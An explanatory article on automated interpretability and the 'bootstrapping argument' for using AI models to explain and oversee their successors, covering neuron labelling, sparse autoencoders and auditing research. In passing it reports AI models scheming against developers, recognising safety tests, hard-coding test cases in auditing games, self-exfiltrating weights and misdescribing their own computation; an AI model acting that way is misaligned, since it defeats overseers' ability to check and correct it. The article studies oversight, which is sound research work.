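# Using capable AI models to interpret other models, and the bootstrapping argument

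## What does it mean for one model to interpret another?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers write a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers inside the network. They don't write the method the finished network uses to translate a sentence or add two numbers, and the network works without anyone knowing that method. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover it from the network's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, sets a practical standard: people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

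For most of the field's short history, people interpreted models by hand. As late as January 2024, the MIT article *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) reported that most successful experiments had needed a great deal of human oversight. By then, researchers had begun using language models for parts of the work, and some hoped that this help would improve as fast as the models did.

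### What there is to explain

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta that anyone can download, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. It then converts the last token's list into a score for every token it could produce next.

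A network's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. The network uses them to compute other numbers from each text, called activations, which differ from one sentence to the next.

A neuron is a computing unit inside a layer. One set of its weights matches a pattern in the incoming list, and another set adds something to the list when the pattern is there. The neuron's activation measures how strong the match is. Suppose a researcher records one neuron over thousands of sentences and finds high activations on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" and almost none elsewhere. The researcher would naturally label the neuron "place names".

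This neuron is imaginary, but some real ones are at least as specific. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons tied to a single person or place in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When they reversed and amplified the activation of one such neuron, the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama fell to 12% of its normal level, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump hardly changed. They found a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 people and places they tested. The causal evidence was weaker in the six other models they studied.

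Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The place-name neuron might also fire on surnames and on brackets in computer code. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that stand for something recognisable.

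The standard tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the first one's activations. Its first half turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, and a penalty during training pushes nearly all of those numbers to zero. Its second half is trained to rebuild the original activations from the few nonzero numbers that remain. If this works, each position in the long list corresponds to one recurring pattern. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that this method found millions of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for San Francisco and one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature responded to the bridge's name in several languages and to a picture of it.

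The rebuilt activations lose some information, though. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by a 16-million-feature autoencoder, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. So a person or machine explaining a model feature by feature starts from an incomplete list of its parts.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out a task together. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one that Claude used when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Claude first activated features for Dallas being in Texas and then features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the "Texas" features for "California" ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. People needed a few hours to read each circuit like this,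 even on prompts only tens of words long.

### Activation patching

The field's basic experiment is to replace something inside a running model and see what changes. The most common form is activation patching, in which the replacement comes from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher then repeats the swap at other layers and positions to locate this information.

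Patching can reveal only the effects of activations that differ between the two prompts. If the place-name neuron fires equally on "Louvre" and "Colosseum", swapping its activation leaves the answer as "Rome", even if the model could not answer without the neuron. To see the neuron's contribution, the researcher needs a second prompt that doesn't mention a place.

The direction of the swap also matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a part C that becomes active only when parts A and B both do. Corrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and corrupting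 it has no visible effect. Real models contain arrangements of this second kind, including backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual one, so a patch with no effect is weak evidence that a part is unused.

Changing part of a model can have a clear effect on its behaviour without revealing what that part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates causal relevance, which means that changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is what the part does. In its example, silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, yet the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region, because the sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. To identify a part's role, a researcher has to state what operation it performs and then find an intervention for which rival accounts would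 predict different results.

### Subject, explainer and scorer

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of interpreting a network into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and check the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders help with the first step. People or language models can do the other two, and when a language model does them, one model is interpreting another.

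The subject model is the model under study. The explainer writes the explanation, and the scorer grades it. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, notes for a university class, describe how this works for a single neuron. The explainer receives passages of text along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. The scorer receives only the description and some text, and predicts the activation on every token. The grade is usually the correlation between predicted and real activations:

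score(E) = average over texts x of corr( a(x, t), â(x, t, E) )

Here E is the explanation, a is the neuron's real activation on token t of text x, â is the scorer's prediction of a from E, and the correlation is computed over the tokens of each text.

Given the label "place names" and the sentence "Maria flew from Lima to Oslo", a good scorer predicts high values on "Lima" and "Oslo" and low values on the other words. If the neuron fires only on capital cities, these predictions are still correct, because Lima and Oslo are both capitals. The predictions are wrong only when a text mentions a place that isn't a capital, such as Chicago.

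A person can do the explainer's job or the scorer's. A human explainer reads the same passages, looks for what the highlighted words share and writes a phrase. A human scorer reads the phrase and guesses where the neuron will fire, or compares two phrases and picks the better one. For *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), an OpenAI project, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues paid contractors both to write explanations and to evaluate them, which let the researchers compare the models with people. The subject is not normally a human, but Atkinson and Feucht's notes include one exception. Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues used a language model to describe what small regions of the human brain respond to, based on brain scans. They used the same procedure on parts of a language model.

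Explaining a circuit takes more human work. The researcher guesses at a mechanism, designs a patching experiment to test the guess, and revises the guess if the result contradicts it. A language model that does this with software tools is an interpretability agent. The scorer need not be a model, because a patching experiment can test whether the change an explanation predicts occurs. This matters because, as Gordon notes, models that explain other models are themselves black boxes, and using a language model as the scorer adds another.

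### Who is stronger than whom

Explainer and subject can stand in four relations, if "stronger" means roughly "more capable in general".

A stronger model can explain a weaker one. In the first large labelling project, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a model about a thousand times smaller, according to outside estimates of GPT-4's size.

Models of about equal strength can explain each other. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, for example, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, among other models, to describe the internals of Llama-3.1-8B.

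A weaker model can explain a stronger one, as when a company uses last year's model to label the features of this year's. The older model is often cheaper to run, which matters when there are millions of features to label. But the newer model may contain concepts that the older one can't describe well.

Finally, a model can explain itself. The simple way is to ask it. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers instead found two parallel paths inside the network, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. A more direct way is to extract activations from the model and feed them to a copy trained to describe them, as Li and colleagues also did with Llama-3.1-8B. They concede that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, since the training changes the copy.

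In most of the early work, a stronger model explained a weaker one. The most capable model at any given time cannot be explained this way, because no stronger model exists. One will probably come along later and could then explain it, but by that time people will have been relying on the older model for months, perhaps to help build its successor. Until then, its developers can use a rival of similar strength, weaker models or the model itself. Good results from GPT-4 on GPT-2 do not establish how well any of these three arrangements works.

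### Labels, mechanisms and verdicts

What the explainer is meant to produce also matters. The narrowest output is a label for one part of the model, such as "place names". A broader one describes a mechanism. For example, a neuron fires on a city, its output activates a feature for the country, and that feature raises the score of the country's language. The broadest is a judgment about the whole model, such as that it has no hidden goal.

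A correct label can leave the mechanism unknown. When OpenAI announced the work of Bills and colleagues, it gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both. Similarly, the place-name neuron could be helping the model recall geography or only marking words that need capitals. Automatic labels can also be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports mismatches between automatic descriptions of features and the text that activates those features, and between the descriptions and the effects of turning the features up.

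A verdict on a model has a wider scope than an account of a mechanism, because it has to hold for inputs that nobody has tried. A circuit traced on one prompt explains the model's behavior on that prompt, and Anthropic wrote that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even there. Finding a suspicious part isn't enough to reach a verdict either. Anthropic found a feature for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet and could make the model sycophantic by turning the feature up, but pointed out that the feature's presence showed only that Claude could be sycophantic.

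Researchers test verdicts with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then see whether an investigator can find it and whether a given tool helps. In *AuditBench* (2026), one model's hidden behaviour was to hard-code test cases, and sparse autoencoders revealed a feature in it for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That feature is a clue, but an investigator can see it and still not work out what the model does. It is also uncertain how far success in these games generalises, because the behaviours are deliberately implanted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool's benefit in the games may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

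An investigator can also reach a correct verdict just by questioning the model and watching what it does, without explaining the mechanism. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that interpretability agents can work from behaviour alone. It also reports that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have so far given these agents no clear advantage.

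## How does the bootstrapping argument go?

The bootstrapping argument is a reason to expect that people can go on understanding AI models as the models grow. Every advance in what models can do also makes them better interpreters, so the supply of interpretation should rise along with the need for it. The argument has four premises:

1. Skilled labour is the main limit on interpretation.
2. Capable models can do that labour.
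3. Their skill at it grows at least as fast as the difficulty of the models they have to explain.
4. Their explanations are accurate, or people can check them.

If all four are true, people can understand each generation of models with help from the last.

### What would support the premises

If labour is the main limit, more hours of work with today's methods should produce much more understanding. The evidence that labour is the main limit comes mostly from researchers' accounts of their own situation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, on Anthropic's research blog, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that a shortage of human researchers holds back alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes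 a similar problem in interpretation, where the usual human cycle of guessing and testing becomes less feasible as models grow.

But the field may lack ideas more than labour. In the 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Daniel Filan asked Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning future systems, how much of the remaining work was finding a better unit to interpret and how much was scaling up. Leike thought both were needed, and that finding the unit could well be much harder. If neurons or features are the wrong units, even a million labels produced overnight would describe the wrong things.

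Researchers can test whether models can do interpretability work by giving them the tasks that human interpreters do. The agents in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* produced useful explanations of circuits, though reliable ones also depended on well-designed tests and working code. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that comparing agents with human experts is difficult, because a model may agree with a published finding by remembering the paper or making an informed guess, and the experts' own explanation may be incomplete. Circuits that nobody has described make a better test, if researchers can establish the right answer some other way.

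The models also have to do nearly all of the work. Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of alignment tasks because the share left to people limits total output. If that share is h, output can grow at most 1/h times, which is a hundredfold at 1% and a thousandfold at 0.1%. Checking counts towards the share, so if a person takes a tenth as long to check an explanation as to write one, output can rise at most tenfold, however many copies of the explainer are running.

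The bootstrapping argument assumes that models get better at explaining other models at least as fast as those models get harder to explain. OpenAI's 2023 neuron project measured these two changes separately, finding that scores rose when the explainer was more capable and fell when the subject was larger. A proper test would measure them together by having each year's best model explain that year's best model and comparing the scores across years.

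In a March 2022 post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Leike conceded that a system useful for alignment research might be similar to one that speeds up AI progress even more. He told Filan a year later that alignment would gain more from automation than capabilities research would, because fewer people worked on it. That follows if both fields get the same number of AI workers, but not if companies allocate them in proportion to existing budgets.

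To show that explanations are accurate, researchers need cases where they know the answer by other means, for instance because they planted the mechanism, or predictions that an experiment could have refuted. It isn't enough for an explanation to sound right, because it can still be wrong. Claude, for example, said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, as taught in school, but it had computed the sum differently.

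### The labour claim and the trust claim

The bootstrapping argument makes two claims, and people can accept one while rejecting the other. The labour claim is that capable models can do the work that interpretation needs. The trust claim is that their explanations can justify confidence in the next, stronger model.

Suppose a model labels a million of a subject model's features overnight, a job that would take people years, and gets 95% of the labels right. A researcher who wants to know where the subject stores geography would find these labels useful. But one of the wrong labels might belong to a feature that activates when the subject recognises a safety test. A developer who reads through the labels would then find nothing alarming and be misled into releasing the subject.

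*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this argument about alignment research in general, and it holds even if no AI agent sabotages anything. Some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and humans make systematic errors in judging them. Agents' work on these tasks will therefore contain errors that nobody detects. Even if every result is correct, the overall estimate of risk that combines them can be overconfident. In interpretation, for example, every label in a sparse autoencoder's list could be right and the verdict "no hidden goal" could still be wrong, because the goal depends on information that the autoencoder failed to capture.

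Some of the best evidence for AI labour comes from tasks where researchers can measure success without taking the AI's word for it. For example, Wen and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In related work on repairing alignment failures, researchers at Anthropic chose failures that already had public benchmarks. They contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

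*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that agents first do empirical research that people can check by experiment, including research on transparency and on detecting scheming (a model secretly working against its developers). People would then use the resulting methods to oversee the research that they can't check directly. This is itself a small bootstrapping argument, and it depends on whether the methods still work where people can't check them.

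### Gradient descent against science

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a December 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains an objection to the labour claim that takes the honesty of the AI helpers for granted. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video would still look fine. The predictor presumably had to work out the swap to forecast the video, so the information should be somewhere inside it. The researchers want to train a "reporter", an added part that reads the predictor's internals and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

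People can supply correct answers for training only in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the predictor has worked out does exactly as well as one that calculates what a person watching the video would believe, so training could produce either. The second will give false answers when a theft is too clever for people to notice.

As one remedy, Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants help people understand more. The assistants speed up science and people learn to recognise subtler thefts, so the training examples come to include cases that would have fooled an unassisted person. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants honestly do their best.

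Their counterexample is that science may need more computation than gradient descent to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors, whether or not anyone understands the adjustment. Scientists, even with AI assistants, add only ideas that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds the way it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would take significantly more computation to train.

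They also limit the computation a safety method can use, because developers will be tempted to skip one that needs too much. If training the unsafe AI takes an amount of computation C, the safe version should take only a little more than C. In the counterexample, training assistants that can pass on everything the AI knows would take much more than C. People therefore get the best understanding possible within the limit, which is less than the AI has. The AI may find a theft that depends on a fact they don't understand. A reporter that copies their beliefs will then answer that the diamond is safe.

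The counterexample shows that explainers aren't guaranteed to keep pace, but it leaves open whether they will. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail, and they concede that someone might yet show that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Their AlphaFold comparison rests on an intuition about the resources required, with no measurement behind it.

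Christiano and colleagues think that if an AI's picture of the world differed from ours in one deep and orderly way, such as having a better theory of physics, science might well do better than gradient descent, and matching the AI's concepts to ours would probably be fairly easy. They worry more about messy knowledge that is useful but has no short explanation.

The assistants in the counterexample also have a harder job than an interpreter, because they must rediscover what the AI knows by studying the world, while an interpreter can study the trained network. Christiano and colleagues make this point themselves, using an example in which aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules unaided, but with the code to run and examine, people might match its parts to everyday things within a few years. The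 objection that the work would take too many resources is therefore weaker against AI-assisted interpretation than against AI-assisted science.

If a single neuron stands for the diamond, researchers can check that they have matched the parts correctly by finding that neuron and examining its connections to other neurons. In the hard cases, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, possibly more complicated than the network itself. That leaves so much freedom in choosing an interpretation that researchers can make up the structure they hoped to find. Looking inside the network may save a great deal of labour, but the interpreter still needs a way to tell whether they have invented the meaning they found.

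*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) returns to the idea of improving people's understanding. Models would act as teachers, helping people keep up with concepts that may be superhuman. Better teachers would help, but people would still need time to learn each concept, and that time is part of the human share of the work.

### From one model to the next

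While ARC looked for cases in which such plans would fail, OpenAI set out to try one. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) aimed to hand almost all the intellectual work of alignment to AI systems, which would work with people to make their successors more aligned. People would mostly review the results, since OpenAI believed that evaluating research is much easier than producing it. It had some evidence that AI can help with evaluation, because people found 50% more flaws on average in a model's summaries when the model wrote critical comments on them. OpenAI also admitted that it had invested too little in interpretability.

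OpenAI presented its May 2023 neuron project as a step towards automating alignment research, and called the approach promising because it "scales with the pace of AI development". This is the bootstrapping argument's premise that models get better at interpreting other models as fast as those models get harder to interpret, though the same announcement reported that explanations scored lower for larger subject models.

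Two months later, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It announced a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, with a fifth of the computing power that the company had secured so far. The team gave itself four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a vast scale, and "iteratively align superintelligence". As the newsletter *AISN 14* explained, the first AI researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would align a still more capable one, and so on. Leike's phrase for this in the interview with Filan was "bootstrap your way up".

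The plan was to use automated interpretability to search the AI researcher's internals for signs of problems. The team would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them. Leike explained that developers would not train the AI researcher to pass these inspections, so the results would be independent evidence of whether it was honest or only pretending to be.

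If interpretation is to carry the whole chain, it has to go like this. People study a small model until they have good reason to trust its explanations. The small model helps them understand a larger one. Once they have good reason to trust the larger one, it helps with a larger one still. The reasoning has the form of a mathematical induction:

- Base case: people have good reason to trust the explanations of some model M₀.
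- Inductive step: if people have good reason to trust the explanations of model Mₙ, those explanations can give them equally good reason to trust Mₙ₊₁.

"Equally good" is important, because even small losses of confidence add up over many steps.

For the base case, people might trust M₀ because they understand it thoroughly. They were far from understanding models that well in 2023, when the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly. They might instead trust M₀ because it is too weak to deceive them. Bills and colleagues hoped that "smaller trustworthy models" could eventually help to audit a whole network, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*. Leike suggested measuring how good a model is at lying consistently, or at copying its own weights out of the company's computers, and comparing this with how much it helps with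 research. A helpful model that is bad at both could serve as M₀. There may be no such model, though. OpenAI conceded in its 2022 plan that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

The neuron project does little to support the inductive step, because GPT-4 was far stronger than the model it explained, whereas the explainer in the chain is always the weaker model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that each step must produce an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The estimate must be both reassuring and calibrated, so that if developers put the risk at 1% for each of a hundred models, about one of them turns out to scheme. Developers can't check calibration by counting outcomes, because nobody will train hundreds of generations. They also can't safely test a doubtful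 model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to reach the estimate by weighing indirect evidence, a task at which human judgement is likely to be unreliable, according to the paper.

Interpreters have one advantage over other overseers. Leike compared a neural network to a brain for which researchers have a perfect scanner, because they can record every activation and change any of them at will. So when a weak explainer makes a claim about a strong subject, people can often test it by experiment, without having to trust either model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* expresses the hope that a model would find it difficult to hide deception from a capable enough agent with a range of such tools. But Leike thought that interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for aligning superintelligence, though any substantial insight from it could be very useful.

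### The Oxford agenda

In January 2026, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford proposed a new version of the programme in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. The paper reports no results. In his proposal, a human expert is involved throughout but doesn't need to know anything about neural networks.

Barez's running example is a doctor who asks why a medical model advised against surgery. An agent proposes several hypotheses, such as that some part of the model responds to the patient's age, or that it responds to risk in general. The agent tests these two by running the model on young patients with many risk factors and old patients with few. It can also consult an "investigator", a language model trained to answer questions about the medical model's activations. If the doctor objects that age counted for too much, the agent edits the medical model's weights and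 tests the result.

Barez acknowledges that interpretability has no systematic ground truth, and proposes judging explanations by the outcomes of interventions instead. On this view, if changing the part that an explanation points to fixes the problem, the explanation was right about which part mattered. This is too generous, because an edit can fix a problem for the wrong reason, just as silencing part of a zebra finch's brain stopped its song without showing what that part did. Still, the test doesn't depend on the explainer's honesty. Barez also wants to try the system on models with planted faults, where the right answer is known in advance.

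The investigator's developers train it on activations from prompts they wrote themselves, so they know the right answers. Barez limits trust in the investigator to the kinds of concept that this training covered. This limit is awkward for the bootstrapping argument because a new generation of models may have concepts that earlier ones lacked, and the investigator has no track record on those concepts.

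One of the proposed checks is also partly circular. To remove a bias, the system can adjust the medical model's weights until the investigator no longer detects the bias. The check then uses the same investigator to test whether the bias is gone. The adjustment may only have produced activations that the investigator misinterprets. Barez's other checks avoid this problem because they examine the edited model's behavior. They involve testing it on a wide variety of patients and looking for the old bias in a new form, such as giving too much weight to a patient's date of birth after the model stops using age.

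## How well do models label the parts of other models?

Researchers have tested the labour claim on labels more than on any other kind of explanation, because labels are short, a computer can grade them, and a network has hundreds of thousands of parts to label. In 2023 one of the strongest models available wrote mostly poor labels. By the end of 2026 the startup Goodfire was arguing that most neurons in a modern language model have one main function, which AI agents can find and describe. The explainers improved a great deal in between, but the models being labelled and the standards for a good label changed too, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from better explainers.

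### Explain, simulate, score

Later work followed the approach that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in May 2023. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and used GPT-4 both to explain its neurons and to score the explanations. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the OpenAI researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 passages and, for each neuron, gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated it most.

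A separate run of GPT-4, called the simulator, then predicted activations from the label on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the label is "place names" and the text is "They left Paris heading north":

| Token | They | left | Paris | heading | north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The simulator correctly predicted an activation on "Paris", missed a weak one on "heading" and wrongly predicted one on "north". The score is the correlation between the two rows. Subtracting each row's average (1.8 and 1.6) from its values, multiplying the differences token by token and adding up the products gives 33.6. The squared differences add up to 48.8 for the real activations and 27.2 for the simulated ones, so the correlation is 33.6 / √(48.8 × 27.2), or about 0.92. If the simulator had predicted 6 on "left" and 0 everywhere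 else, the score would have been about −0.29. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so halving every prediction would leave the score at 0.92.

Most neurons rarely fire, so a random sample of text may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, calculated on a mix of random passages and the passages that activate the neuron most. This mix gives strong activations much more weight than they have in ordinary text.

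A more demanding test puts the predictions back into the model. The researcher runs GPT-2 with the simulated activations in place of the real ones and measures how far its next-token probabilities shift. The same run with the neuron's average activation provides the comparison:

ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with the average activation)

A score of 1 means GPT-2's output is unchanged, and a score of 0 means the label is no more useful than knowing the neuron's average activation. Bills and colleagues treated this score as the best measure, but it takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. A label could help GPT-4 predict activations while meaning nothing to people, so they also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

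OpenAI released GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. Human labellers did better than GPT-4. Scores rose slowly as the labelling model became more capable. They also rose when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

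These numbers come from one early model labelling the neurons of a much older one, so they are little guide to how well a current model would label the same neurons. One experiment remains more useful. The researchers had GPT-4 label a random direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. They then adjusted the direction so that its activations fitted the label's predictions more closely, and repeated the two steps. In the layer used for comparison, these directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the neurons. The explainer, scorer and subject models were the same in both cases, so the gain came entirely from the choice of what to label. The 0.718 is somewhat inflated, because the procedure optimised the directions for the score itself.

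### Scoring millions of features

Sparse autoencoders soon gave researchers millions of features to label, and simulation was too slow for that because a large model had to make a prediction for every token of every passage. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced simulation with easier questions. A sparse autoencoder feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of the relevant contexts, so they reasoned that a good label mainly has to specify when the feature is on.

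In detection scoring, the scorer reads a label and five passages and judges whether each passage activates the feature. For the label "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", it should choose a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, a related method, the scorer reads passages with particular tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

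Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. For example, a feature might fire on "bank" only when the text is about rivers, but be labeled "the word *bank*". The label identifies the right token, so it would do well at fuzzing. It would do worse at detection, because the scorer would also choose passages about money.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The group also found that the models' labels were similar to those written by people.

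The choice of passages shown to the explainer affected its labels. If it sees only the strongest activations, the label tends to be precise but too narrow. For example, a place-name feature that fires most strongly on capitals would be labelled "capital cities", which omits its weaker response to villages. Sampling evenly from strong to weak activations sometimes produced labels too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues found that random sampling from a wide range covered more of a feature's behaviour, but sometimes covered its strongest activations less well.

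They also found features that are easier to describe by their effects. One feature made the model produce words connected with reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description. For such features they proposed intervention scoring, in which the researcher turns the feature up and lets the model write. The score is how much more likely a scorer finds the label after reading this text than after reading the model's normal text.

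Explaining features by their effects on the output could help when the subject is more capable than the explainer. Describing what activates a feature requires the explainer to approximate everything the subject computed up to that point, which it may not be able to do, while describing the feature's effect only requires it to find a pattern in some text. Paulo and colleagues therefore expect that some features of very capable models will remain easy to explain by their effects.

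### A small explainer trained for the job

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, went back to neurons. Working at Transluce, a research lab, they labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, and each sign got its own label. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama to act as a fast simulator.
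2. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and kept the label that the simulator scored highest.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the winning labels and used it to label every neuron, now keeping the best of 25 attempts.
4. They trained another copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 8,000 neurons' worth of those labels.

Keeping the best of many attempts helps because a model's attempts vary widely. For one neuron, GPT-4o-mini's attempts included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. The gains shrink quickly after the first few attempts.

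To compare the automatic labels with a person's, Choi and colleagues had four human experts describe some neurons, then asked the one who scored consistently higher, a member of their team, to describe 100 more. This expert saw the same passages as the explainer and could check drafts against the simulator. The automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the automatic label scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The comparison slightly favored the explainer, because it had 25 attempts per neuron against the expert's three and the simulator had learned from labels much like the explainer's. When the scorer was a Llama-3.1-70B not trained for the task, the automatic labels still scored higher, but by less (0.38 to 0.34).

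The difference in labour is far larger than the difference in quality. The expert needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron, so labelling even one sign of every neuron would take about 27,500 hours, or fourteen working years. The automatic labels for both signs cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The labour claim is therefore true for this one task in a model of this size.

The small Llama trained in the last step scored higher than the GPT-4o-mini that taught it. The explainer and its subject were the same size and began as the same model. Evidently, a labeller doesn't need to be much stronger than its subject if it has been trained on good examples. This is encouraging for the bootstrapping argument, where the explainer may not be stronger than its subject.

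Training helped less than this may suggest, though. An untrained GPT-4o-mini reached the same score as the trained one by making 150 attempts instead of 50, and the second round of training added much less than the first. Choi and colleagues showed that training can make up for modest ability, but they did not test their small models against the strongest general models of the day. Simple changes to the prompt also had an effect. Highlighting the active tokens worked better than Bills and colleagues' method of listing a number next to every token, and asking the explainer to reason step by step made its labels worse. Some of the poor results of 2023 must therefore have come from how the researchers presented the data to GPT-4.

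All these scores compare a label with a neuron whose true description nobody knows. Atkinson and Feucht report one test with known answers, in which Singh, Hsu and colleagues built artificial units that respond to a chosen theme, such as mathematics or sarcasm. A language model recovered the theme in 88% of cases, and in about 67% when the units were noisy or the set of texts was restricted. The texts came from the same dataset as the themes, which probably made the task easier.

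### Agents that experiment on neurons

A model that labels a neuron from a fixed set of passages can't test its guess on new ones. If every passage that activates the neuron mentions Denver, the neuron might respond to the city, to Colorado or to mountain towns. Checking whether it also activates on a sentence about Boulder would help narrow this down. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that uses a neuron's activations to revise its label over several rounds. On three open models, the system's labels predicted activations better than labels written in a single pass.

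Goodfire gave agents more freedom. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had research agents run their own experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, and then describe those neurons. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, so most neurons are idle on any given token.

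Before studying labels, Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons matter at a time by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range. An explainer can therefore focus on a neuron's strong activations and ignore the weak ones, where labels had always performed worst.

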